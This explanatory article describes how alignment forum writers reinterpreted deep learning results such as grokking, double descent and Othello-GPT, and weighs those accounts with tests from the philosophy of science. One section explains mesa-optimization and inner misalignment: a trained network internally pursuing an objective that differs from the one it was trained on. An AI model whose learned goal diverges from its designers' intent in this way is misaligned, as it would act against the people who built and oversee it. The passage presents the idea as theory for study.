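# How alignment forums reinterpreted academic deep learning results, and what the reinterpretations explained

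## Which academic results did alignment forums take up, and what ideas did they bring to them?

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are two linked websites where people discuss AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. Much of the discussion concerns deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. From about 2019, writers on the two sites offered their own explanations of several published deep learning results that had puzzled researchers. Some ran new experiments on the networks involved, while others used ideas from alignment theory to comment on existing experiments.

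### How the forums work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for alignment researchers. The sites share a codebase, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from about 2021, gives the membership as 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Anyone else can submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, while the post is public on LessWrong.

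Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Users earn karma too, and it gives their votes more weight. Under the rules in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000. Moderators also "curate" a few posts, marking them as especially good and emailing them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

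The annual review, which LessWrong's staff call "kind of like our site's peer review process", is a slower check. It covers posts that are one to two years old. Users nominate posts with preliminary votes, spend about a month writing reviews, and then hold a final vote in which each extra vote for the same post uses more of a voter's points than the last. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Of these, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 earned a place in the site's "Best of" collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

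This is still quite different from peer review at a journal or conference, where an editor or committee assigns a few specialists to a manuscript and their reports help decide whether the venue publishes it. On the forums, publication comes first, and whether anyone checks the technical claims depends on who reads the post and has time to respond.

A high karma score is decent evidence that forum readers found a post interesting, but fairly weak evidence that anyone checked it. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) had more Alignment Forum karma than any earlier post, and a moderator had curated it, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the result followed from basic theory. The moderator then wrote that the curation was "no longer particularly endorsed" and had rested mostly on two colleagues' judgement. Another reader admitted upvoting the post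 despite already thinking that it was not new evidence for the claim readers drew from it.

Neel Nanda, who wrote two of the main forum reinterpretations, described his first serious experience of peer review in a self-review under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. He found the process tedious, and it pushed some of his more interesting speculation into an appendix. But he thought the writing, ideas and experiments came out much better, and largely credited a co-author for this. The organisers of *An Alignment Journal* plan to give the field a more conventional venue, with its own editorial board.

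### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The lists the layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

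Training loss is the loss on the examples that the program uses to adjust the weights. Test loss is the loss on examples that researchers hold back. A network overfits when its training loss is low and its test loss is high. In the extreme case, it has memorised the training examples and learned nothing that carries over to new ones.

Weight decay is a common remedy. In its simplest form, the program minimises

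$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $L(w)$ is the training loss, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights. The hope is that this is also the simpler solution, though small weights and simplicity are not the same thing.

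The transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. It breaks its input into units called tokens (pieces of words, or moves in a game) and keeps a running vector for each position in the sequence. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + f(x_{\text{before}}).$$

Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream vector into a score for every possible next token. Since layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, it is a natural place to look for what a transformer has computed partway through.

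Researchers often train a probe, a simple model that reads a chosen variable from a network's activations, such as whether a particular square on a game board is empty. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, which makes its successes harder to interpret. Nanda (2023) points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a sufficiently powerful probe could extract just the list of moves from the network and work out the board from scratch. Researchers would then learn very little about the network from the probe's accuracy.

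Even a linear probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations or weights and see whether the behaviour changes as their account predicts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example. Researchers had found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

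### The results

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model gets larger. The second fall was surprising because textbook accounts of overfitting suggest that error should keep rising. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed the pattern in standard image classification and translation networks, and found versions of it as training time or the amount of data grows. The peak comes when models are "just barely able to fit the train set", according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*. The effect is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before the 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues that made it widely known.

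Grokking is a delay between memorising and generalising. In January 2022 Alethea Power and four colleagues at OpenAI reported it in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where the count wraps round). The networks first fitted their training examples while failing on unseen ones, then much later, and quite suddenly, got the unseen ones right too. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

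Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves from randomly played games. In October 2022 they reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, and that editing the activations to represent a different board state changed which moves it predicted.

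The Botvinick post concerned meta-reinforcement learning. Researchers at DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks. A recurrent network carries a memory forward from one step to the next. The network kept improving within a task even after the researchers froze its weights, so what it learned had to be stored in its activations.

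Singular learning theory is a body of mathematics, unlike these other cases, which are experimental findings. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour.

### The ideas that forum writers brought

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network computes. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step. For example, an induction head is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Transformers form induction heads in a fairly short stretch of training, and their ability to learn from context improves abruptly at the same time. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022)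 calls this kind of jump a phase change and argues that grokking is closely related to it.

The linear representation hypothesis is a guess about the form in which networks store what they compute. It holds that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network keeps track of, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Roughly,

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots,$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction for one feature and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Nanda's reason for expecting this is that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily pick out any combination of features stored in this way. The hypothesis makes claims that researchers can check. If a network has computed a feature and uses it later on, a linear probe should find it, and moving the activations along its direction should change the network's behaviour. The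 original Othello-GPT result looked like a counterexample, since linear probes for black and white pieces had done badly.

Mesa-optimization comes from alignment theory, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights, but the network it produces usually isn't. An image classifier, for example, gives accurate answers because training shaped it to, without running any search of its own.

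Sometimes, though, training might produce a network that runs such a search. Hubinger and colleagues then call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (they take *mesa* as the Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*). The base objective is the loss or reward used in training. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search aims at, and no programmer specifies it directly. The two objectives can favor the same behavior throughout training but different behavior afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may competently head for the red objects. They call the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem.

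"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer by what happens inside the system, so good performance alone cannot establish that a network is one. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The paper relies on theory rather than concrete examples, so a published network that seemed to fit the definition was bound to interest forum readers.

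The table pairs each result with its main interpretation on the forums. For singular learning theory, it lists Jesse Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, which came 41st in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. For double descent, it lists Evan Hubinger's post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019).

| Result | Published | Main forum reading | Posted | Idea applied |
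|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 2016 to 2018 | *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* | 2020 | Mesa-optimization |
| Deep double descent | December 2019 | Hubinger | December 2019 | Simplicity bias as a cause of mesa-optimization |
| Grokking | January 2022 | Nanda and Lieberum | August 2022 | Circuits and phase changes |
| Othello-GPT | October 2022 | Nanda | March 2023 | Linear representation hypothesis |
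| Singular learning theory | 2000s onward | Hoogland | 2023 | The theory itself, as an account of why networks generalise |

"Academic" and "forum" are loose labels here, based more on where work first appeared than on who did it. The grokking paper came from a company, OpenAI. Nanda had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a leading researcher on transformer circuits, and was about to join DeepMind when he spoke to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) in February. He published his Othello post in March, as a personal project whose core results took him about 20 hours. It then became a workshop paper by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Martin Wattenberg, of Harvard, had also co-written the original Othello-GPT paper. The grokking post also became a peer-reviewed paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic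 Interpretability* (2023). The posts on double descent and meta-reinforcement learning commented on other people's experiments and contained no new ones to submit for publication.

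## How can an added explanation be told from a new name?

A forum writer's redescription of a published result adds an explanation if it lets people work out things they could not get from the original report: what to expect next, what to change, what to rule out, or how to derive one result from another. Otherwise, the writer has only renamed the result. The two are easy to confuse because a good new name also makes readers feel that they understand the result better.

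Specialists disagree about this even when they study the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that reverse-engineered the same algorithmic task and published contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. The paper proposes judging explanations by a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, most of which have a formula. Six tests, some from that list and some from older sources, cover most of the disputes in the forum cases, and an account can pass some tests and fail others.

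### Substitution

A new term is only a name if everything that followed from the claim still follows when the claim is restated in the old vocabulary.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Fake Explanations* illustrates the difference with a classroom story. A teacher shows physics students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students guess at causes, but the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. Yudkowsky imagines a student who answers "heat conduction", and points out that the student could just as well have said "magic". Conduction, properly understood, implies a warm near side, so a student who uses it to explain a cool one would have used it to explain any result.

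One commenter objected that heat conduction, unlike phlogiston (the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off), has equations that people can check against measurements. A reply agreed, but only for someone who knows the equations and applies them. A term's meaning can depend on a theory stated elsewhere, and a tester who doesn't know that theory will delete the term and notice no loss. For example, calling a network a "mesa-optimizer" implies a claim about search inside it. The tester has to write out such claims before deleting any terms.

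### Prediction fixed in advance

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, which are series of theories that keep a common core while their proponents revise the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if each revision predicts some unexpected fact and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain results that were already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls this a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

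Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, also from 2007. He says believers in phlogiston always adjusted their account of how it related to fire after seeing the fire. He advises asking what a belief rules out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a number, which they call precision:

$$\text{Prec}(E) = \mathbb{E}[\log P(x \mid E)],$$

the average log probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data $x$, assuming that $E$ is true. Suppose a network's test accuracy could rise at once, rise late, never rise, or rise and fall back. An account that gives each outcome a probability of one quarter has a precision of −2 bits. An account that gives 97% to a late rise and 1% to each alternative has a precision of about −0.24 bits, so it takes a much bigger risk.

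A bold prediction also has to come out right. The bigger difficulty with the forum posts is that most concern results that were already public, and a writer who has seen the results can pick an account that fits them. Old data can still test an account if the writer didn't build it around them, but outsiders usually can't check that.

### Intervention

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that a causal explanation shows how an outcome would differ if someone changed one factor and left the other influences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) surveys this family of views. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. By this standard, an explanation of a neural network's behavior should let an experimenter choose a change and predict its effect.

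Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, gives experimenters plenty to work with. Kataria tried 384 combinations of settings for small networks learning modular arithmetic, and fitted a formula for the number of training steps before the network generalises:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto \frac{1}{D^{2.04} \times \lambda^{0.64} \times \eta^{0.5} \times H^{0.27}}.$$

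Here $H$ is the network's width, $D$ the fraction of all possible examples that it trains on, $\eta$ the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes the network generalise about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it generalise only 1.2 times sooner. Nearly every network grokked with weight decay at 1.0 or above, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1.

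But this formula comes from fitting a curve. People can use it to shorten the wait, though it doesn't explain why the exponent on data is close to 2, and Kataria leaves open whether that value holds beyond modular arithmetic. So an account can pass the intervention test quite well without explaining most of why the effect occurs.

### Discrimination

A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made it more likely. In symbols, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

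$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The left side is the odds on $H$ after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A comment under *Bayesian Mindset*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the ratio as how much more likely the observations would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

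Suppose someone gives a forum account a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. An experiment then produces a result that was 90% likely if the account is right and 90% likely if it is wrong. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the chance stays at 20%, however striking the result looks. If the result had been only 30% likely if the account is wrong, the ratio would be 3, the odds would become 3 to 4, and the chance would rise to about 43%.

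Rohin Shah objected to the post about Matt Botvinick's work on the grounds that basic theory already predicted the result. $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$ is hard to estimate because "not $H$" includes every rival account, even those nobody has thought of. A reader who knows few rivals tends to underestimate it and so be too impressed by the evidence.

### Unification

Philip Kitcher proposed that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many results. In Newton's mechanics, for example, the same few steps yield both the path of a cannonball and the orbit of a planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* groups Kitcher's view with Michael Friedman's as "unificationist".

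Ayonrinde and Jaburi again supply a formula:

$$\text{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right].$$

One way to tell an added explanation from a new name is to compare the joint probability it gives a set of results with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose an explanation gives each of two results a 50% chance, but implies that either both occur or neither does. The joint probability is one half, which is twice the product of one quarter, so the explanation scores one bit. An explanation that treats the results as unrelated scores zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that circuit research does poorly on this measure because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. They also worry that cataloguing a network's features could end up like naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

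Bad unifications are easy to produce, though. "Everything acts according to its nature" covers every result but lets nobody derive any of them. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) borrows a useful two-part test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern is real if some finite description captures the data more briefly than listing them would and supports predictions clearly better than chance. The "nature" theory is short but doesn't support such predictions.

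### Reach

The last test is whether an account holds outside the setup where its author developed it, since people can overfit explanations to the cases they studied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "fruitfulness" as the probability that an explanation assigns to data its author could not have seen, and compare it to a network's performance on held-out examples.

One symptom is that the explanation is easy to patch. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of

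$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. No small edit then improves the fit by more than it costs in extra complexity. If researchers have to add a clause for every new network, a good fit to the tenth network says little about the original idea.

An explanation can be criticized for its limited reach and still be correct. For example, an account of how one network adds numbers can be exactly right about that network and useless for any other.

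### The dispute over learning speeds

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued that the two are the same phenomenon. They think a network learns several "patterns", or ways of getting examples right. Memorisation is learned fairly quickly but works badly on new examples. More general patterns work well on new examples but are slow to learn, so test performance improves late if training ends up favouring them.

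They wrote this down as a small model. The chance that pattern $i$ gets a training example right at time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (t - b_i)}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the pattern's ceiling, $\alpha_i$ its learning speed and $b_i$ the time at which it takes off. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does, so training accuracy is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i(t))$. Each pattern also has a number $g_i$ for how well it carries over to new examples. Where several patterns work at once, test accuracy depends on the average of their $g_i$, unless one pattern is "preferred", in which case only its own value counts. With a quick heuristic, a somewhat slower memorising pattern and a slow general one, the model produces curves like those of double descent or grokking, depending only on the ceilings of the heuristic and the general pattern.

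Quintin Pope reviewed the paper in a 2023 LessWrong roundup of grokking research, and did not see how "different patterns are learned at different speeds" explained anything. It doesn't explain why some patterns are learned more slowly, or what determines whether memorising or generalising is easier for a network. Pope compared it to saying that bricks fall because it is their nature to move towards the ground. One of the paper's authors replied that the aim was to treat grokking and double descent as the same thing, which is more like moving from "bricks fall" and "rocks fall" to "objects fall". The author added that the paper made no "grand claims about explaining everything".

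Pope is relying on substitution, and the equations largely bear this out. The speeds are inputs, and so is the preference for the general pattern. Suppose that the network has fully learned both a memorising pattern with $g = 0$ and a general pattern with $g = 1$. Both patterns now work on every training example, so without a preference the model averages them and test accuracy sticks at 50% forever. It reaches 100% only because Davies and colleagues stipulate that the general pattern wins. That is the part of grokking that most needed explaining. The model also has four adjustable numbers per pattern, or twelve for three patterns. (Freeborn recalls John von Neumann's reported boast that he could fit an elephant with four.)

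The author relies on unification, which is a fair defence as far as it goes. Recognising that bricks and rocks fall in the same way was progress even before anyone had a theory of gravity. A single statement about objects, replacing separate ones about bricks and rocks, can also be tested on anything else someone might drop.

Davies and colleagues did check new cases. If model size plays the same role as training time, grokking should also appear as networks get bigger. They trained transformers of increasing width on division modulo 97 and found that it did. They also looked for an early, temporary improvement in grokking like the one in double descent, and found a small one. It occurs because the network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero. This rule covers only about 1% of the possible problems, but the improvement is visible in the original grokking paper's curves, although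 that paper doesn't mention it.

The result on model size does little to distinguish between the explanations. Pope pointed out that larger models tend to learn faster and generalise better anyway, given the same number of training steps, and the author agreed. If both sides expected the result, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The early bump is somewhat better evidence, since someone who thought of grokking only as memorising and then generalising had no particular reason to look for it.

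"Speed" also partly passes the intervention test, mostly because of earlier research that Davies and colleagues cite. Heckel and Yilmaz eliminated double descent by adjusting the step sizes of different layers so that their learning curves lined up. Stephenson and Lee avoided it by removing slow features or speeding them up. "Speed" explains the effects of weight decay less well. In double descent, weight decay can stop a network from learning slow features, yet in grokking it makes generalisation come sooner. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorisation, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

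### What would settle it

Someone would have to measure memorising speed and generalising speed separately, use them to predict where grokking starts, and beat simpler predictions. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) come close. They trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo ten different primes. They measured memorising speed by timing how long each network took to fit random labels, which have no rule to find, and generalising speed by timing how long it took to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division problems. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising time falls more steeply, so the two curves cross at some size. Song and Ye expected consistent grokking to begin around that size.

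The crossing point ranked the ten primes almost perfectly by the network size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 is perfect), but it typically overestimated that size by about 48%. It improved on predictions based only on whether a network has room to memorise its training data. Song and Ye estimate that their networks store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the training data for the prime 113 takes roughly 55,000 parameters. But they found that some networks with more than enough room still generalised straight away.

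They also fitted curves to results for primes up to 139 and extrapolated that no network of any size would consistently grok beyond a prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). None of the sizes they tried consistently grokked at 193, 197 or 199, although there were five exceptions to the prediction at 173, 181 and 191. The prediction was risky and roughly right, and nobody could have derived it from the phrase "different speeds" alone.

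Song and Ye measure generalising time on the same task they use to detect grokking, and with nearly the same threshold, so part of the agreement is built in. Only the memorising time is independent. The size of the error also changes with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating whenever they change.

As for Pope's question about why the speeds differ, there is now a partial answer. Memorising time depends mainly on the share $f$ of a network's capacity that the data would fill:

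$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}.$$

Each additional tenth of capacity roughly triples the time. Song and Ye don't account for generalising time as well, and their theoretical models don't reproduce how it changes with the prime and the network's size. Researchers have gone further in simpler systems. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points to solvable models, including linear ones, in which they derive the time to grok from the sample size, the regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) and the geometry of the problem. Pope was asking for this kind of explanation, in which the speeds are derived rather than assumed.

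Grokking and double descent can both involve two processes running at different rates, but they may have different causes. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tracked a network's internal representation separately from the final layer that turns it into answers. In standard grokking tasks, the representation improved gradually while the final layer ran ahead of it and fitted the training data. In their double descent example, which used deliberately wrong labels, the representation got worse for a while, and then the wrong labels came to dominate the final layer's updates. Double descent disappeared when they removed the wrong labels.

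*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) offers a competing unification, analysing both phenomena through a network's effective number of parameters, measured separately on training and test inputs. Davies and colleagues could still be right, but their success in covering both phenomena is weaker evidence for an explanation based on learning speeds, because another approach covers them too.

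### What a shared name is good for

Even if Pope was right about the 2023 paper, the relabelling may have been worth doing. Song and Ye say their framework builds on the idea of patterns learned at different rates, and they credit Davies and colleagues with using it to connect grokking and double descent. Researchers can use a shared name to find other literature to read and measurements to borrow.

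Names can also mislead. Pope, who doubts that grokking matters much for understanding deep learning, disliked the word "grokking" because it suggests sudden insight. In one well-known plot, the change looks sudden only because the axis is logarithmic, and it actually takes up most of the training run. A commenter preferred "delayed generalisation", which emphasises the delay.

Prompting a good experiment is different from explaining its result. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation gets credit for later data according to the probability it assigned to them. A name that assigned them no probability therefore gets no credit, even if it led someone to run the experiment. The forgotten training run that reportedly revealed grokking was very fruitful in the ordinary sense, but it didn't explain anything.

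## What did the linear reanalysis of Othello-GPT find?

A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence might memorise correlations between items or build an internal model of whatever produces the sequence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to find out which it does, because Othello is simple but has far too many possible games to memorise.

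In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so working out the current position from a list of moves takes some effort.

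### The original experiment

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its input is a list of squares, such as "D3, E3", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. (A second version, trained on championship games between people, did worse, at 5.17%.)

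To test for memorisation, they trained another copy of Othello-GPT without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square of the board from the network's activations as empty, black or white. The linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

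where $x$ is the residual stream vector, $W$ is a table of learned weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. At the best layer, it got 20.4% of squares wrong. A linear probe on an untrained network got 26.7% wrong, so training had apparently made little difference.

The nonlinear probe adds one intermediate step,

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\, \text{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its best error rate was 1.7%. On an untrained network it did no better than 25.4%, which is good evidence that the probe wasn't simply working out the board for itself from traces of the move list.

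Li and colleagues also checked that the network uses this information. They took a partly played game, chose a square and changed the activations until the nonlinear probe read a different state there. They did this by gradient descent on the activations instead of the weights:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers bring back information about the original board from earlier positions in the sequence. So the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

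If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. On 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On 1,000 boards that legal play can never reach, it averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without. The unreachable boards are the stronger test because the network can't have memorised their legal moves.

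By late 2022, Li and colleagues had shown that the network represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves. They also concluded that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Why the nonlinear result mattered

This conclusion was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, which Nanda and colleagues trace to Tomáš Mikolov's 2013 work on word vectors. Othello-GPT clearly used a representation of the board, but linear probes couldn't find it.

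In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes two possibilities. The network might store the board in a nonlinear form that its later layers can use directly, or it might store simpler features linearly, which the probe combines to work out the colours. He leaned towards simpler features, but took the successful edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear form. A nonlinear form would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability, because much of his picture of how computation maps onto activations would have been wrong.

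He also distrusted the methods, because gradient descent can push activations into states that the network never reaches by itself. He thought that anyone who understood the representation should be able to read and change it with simpler tools.

### The neuron that changed its meaning

Nanda didn't start by looking for a better set of labels. He started with activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two nearly identical inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the difference in output comes with it. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, which made the square C0 illegal when it had been legal before. (He numbers columns from zero, so C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal.)

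Most of the network did not matter for this change, but copying over a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored about 75% of the original score for C0.

He then looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where this neuron was most active. In some of them D1 was black and E2 was white, while in others it was the reverse, so averaging over black and white hid the pattern. When he reversed the colours on every other move, he found that D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

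This fits the rules of Othello. If C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own, then playing at C0 traps the disc on D1, so C0 is legal. The neuron also directly raised the network's score for C0. Representing discs as "mine" and "theirs" lets the network use the same rule for both players, instead of separate rules for black and white, because black's legal moves become white's if every disc on the board changes colour.

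Nearly all of the neuron's high activations came from boards with the diagonal, but its activation was negative on many other boards that had it, so Nanda thought he was probably missing some further condition.

Nanda's notes from the time include the guess "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". To test it, he trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the middle of the game (he left out the first and last five moves), and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. Nanda had been thinking in terms of the "next" and "previous" player, and Chris Olah later suggested the clearer terms "my" and "their" colour.

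### Turn, ownership and colour

A single occupied square shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then $c = t \times m$.

| About to move | Disc belongs to | $t$ | $m$ | $c = t \times m$ |
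|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player about to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores $t$ and $m$ along two directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them,

$$f = at + bm + k,$$

and it needs $f$ to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black cases, $f$ equals $a + b + k$ and $-a - b + k$, which average to $k$. For the two white cases, it equals $a - b + k$ and $-a + b + k$, which also average to $k$. But $k$ can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right. The best that a probe can do is three out of four.

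Ownership is trivial by comparison. Setting $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $k = 0$ gives $f = m$ exactly.

The example also explains Nanda's two probes. If black is always about to move, $t$ is always +1 and colour equals $m$. If white is always about to move, colour equals $-m$. So a linear probe for colour should work on either set of positions separately, with opposite directions for the two sets, and fail on a mix of the two.

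A nonlinear probe can handle the mixture, because

$$t \times m = |t + m| - 1 = \text{ReLU}(t + m) + \text{ReLU}(-t - m) - 1.$$

This takes only two hidden units per square, and Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like it.

Later evidence suggests that the network really does store whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the network and read the turn from it with a linear probe at over 99% accuracy. The "black to play" and "white to play" directions were almost exact opposites, much like the +1 and −1 in the example. When Baldwin reversed the turn early in the network, the later layers rebuilt the board to match, though with some mistakes. (Turn is a little more than counting odd and even moves, since a player with no legal move has to pass.)

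### The published results

In December 2023, Nanda and colleagues presented a more systematic version of the reanalysis at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Andrew Lee, who ran all the experiments, trained the linear probes on whole games, with labels that switch every move, and tested them on 1,000 new games.

| Labels | Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Most common state for that square and move number | 61.8% |
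| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear probe | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe slightly outperforms the nonlinear probe that used the old ones. Its accuracy is 90.9% at the first layer and reaches 99% by the fifth.

The 75% for colour is only about 13 points better than the 61.8% scored by always guessing the most common state for each square and move number.

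To check that the network uses these directions, Lee also repeated the editing experiment. Instead of running gradient descent, he added a multiple of the probe's direction for the desired state to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, p_d,$$

where $d$ is "mine", "yours" or "empty". He used 1,000 test boards and Li and colleagues' way of counting errors. He also tried erasing discs, which never happens in a real game.

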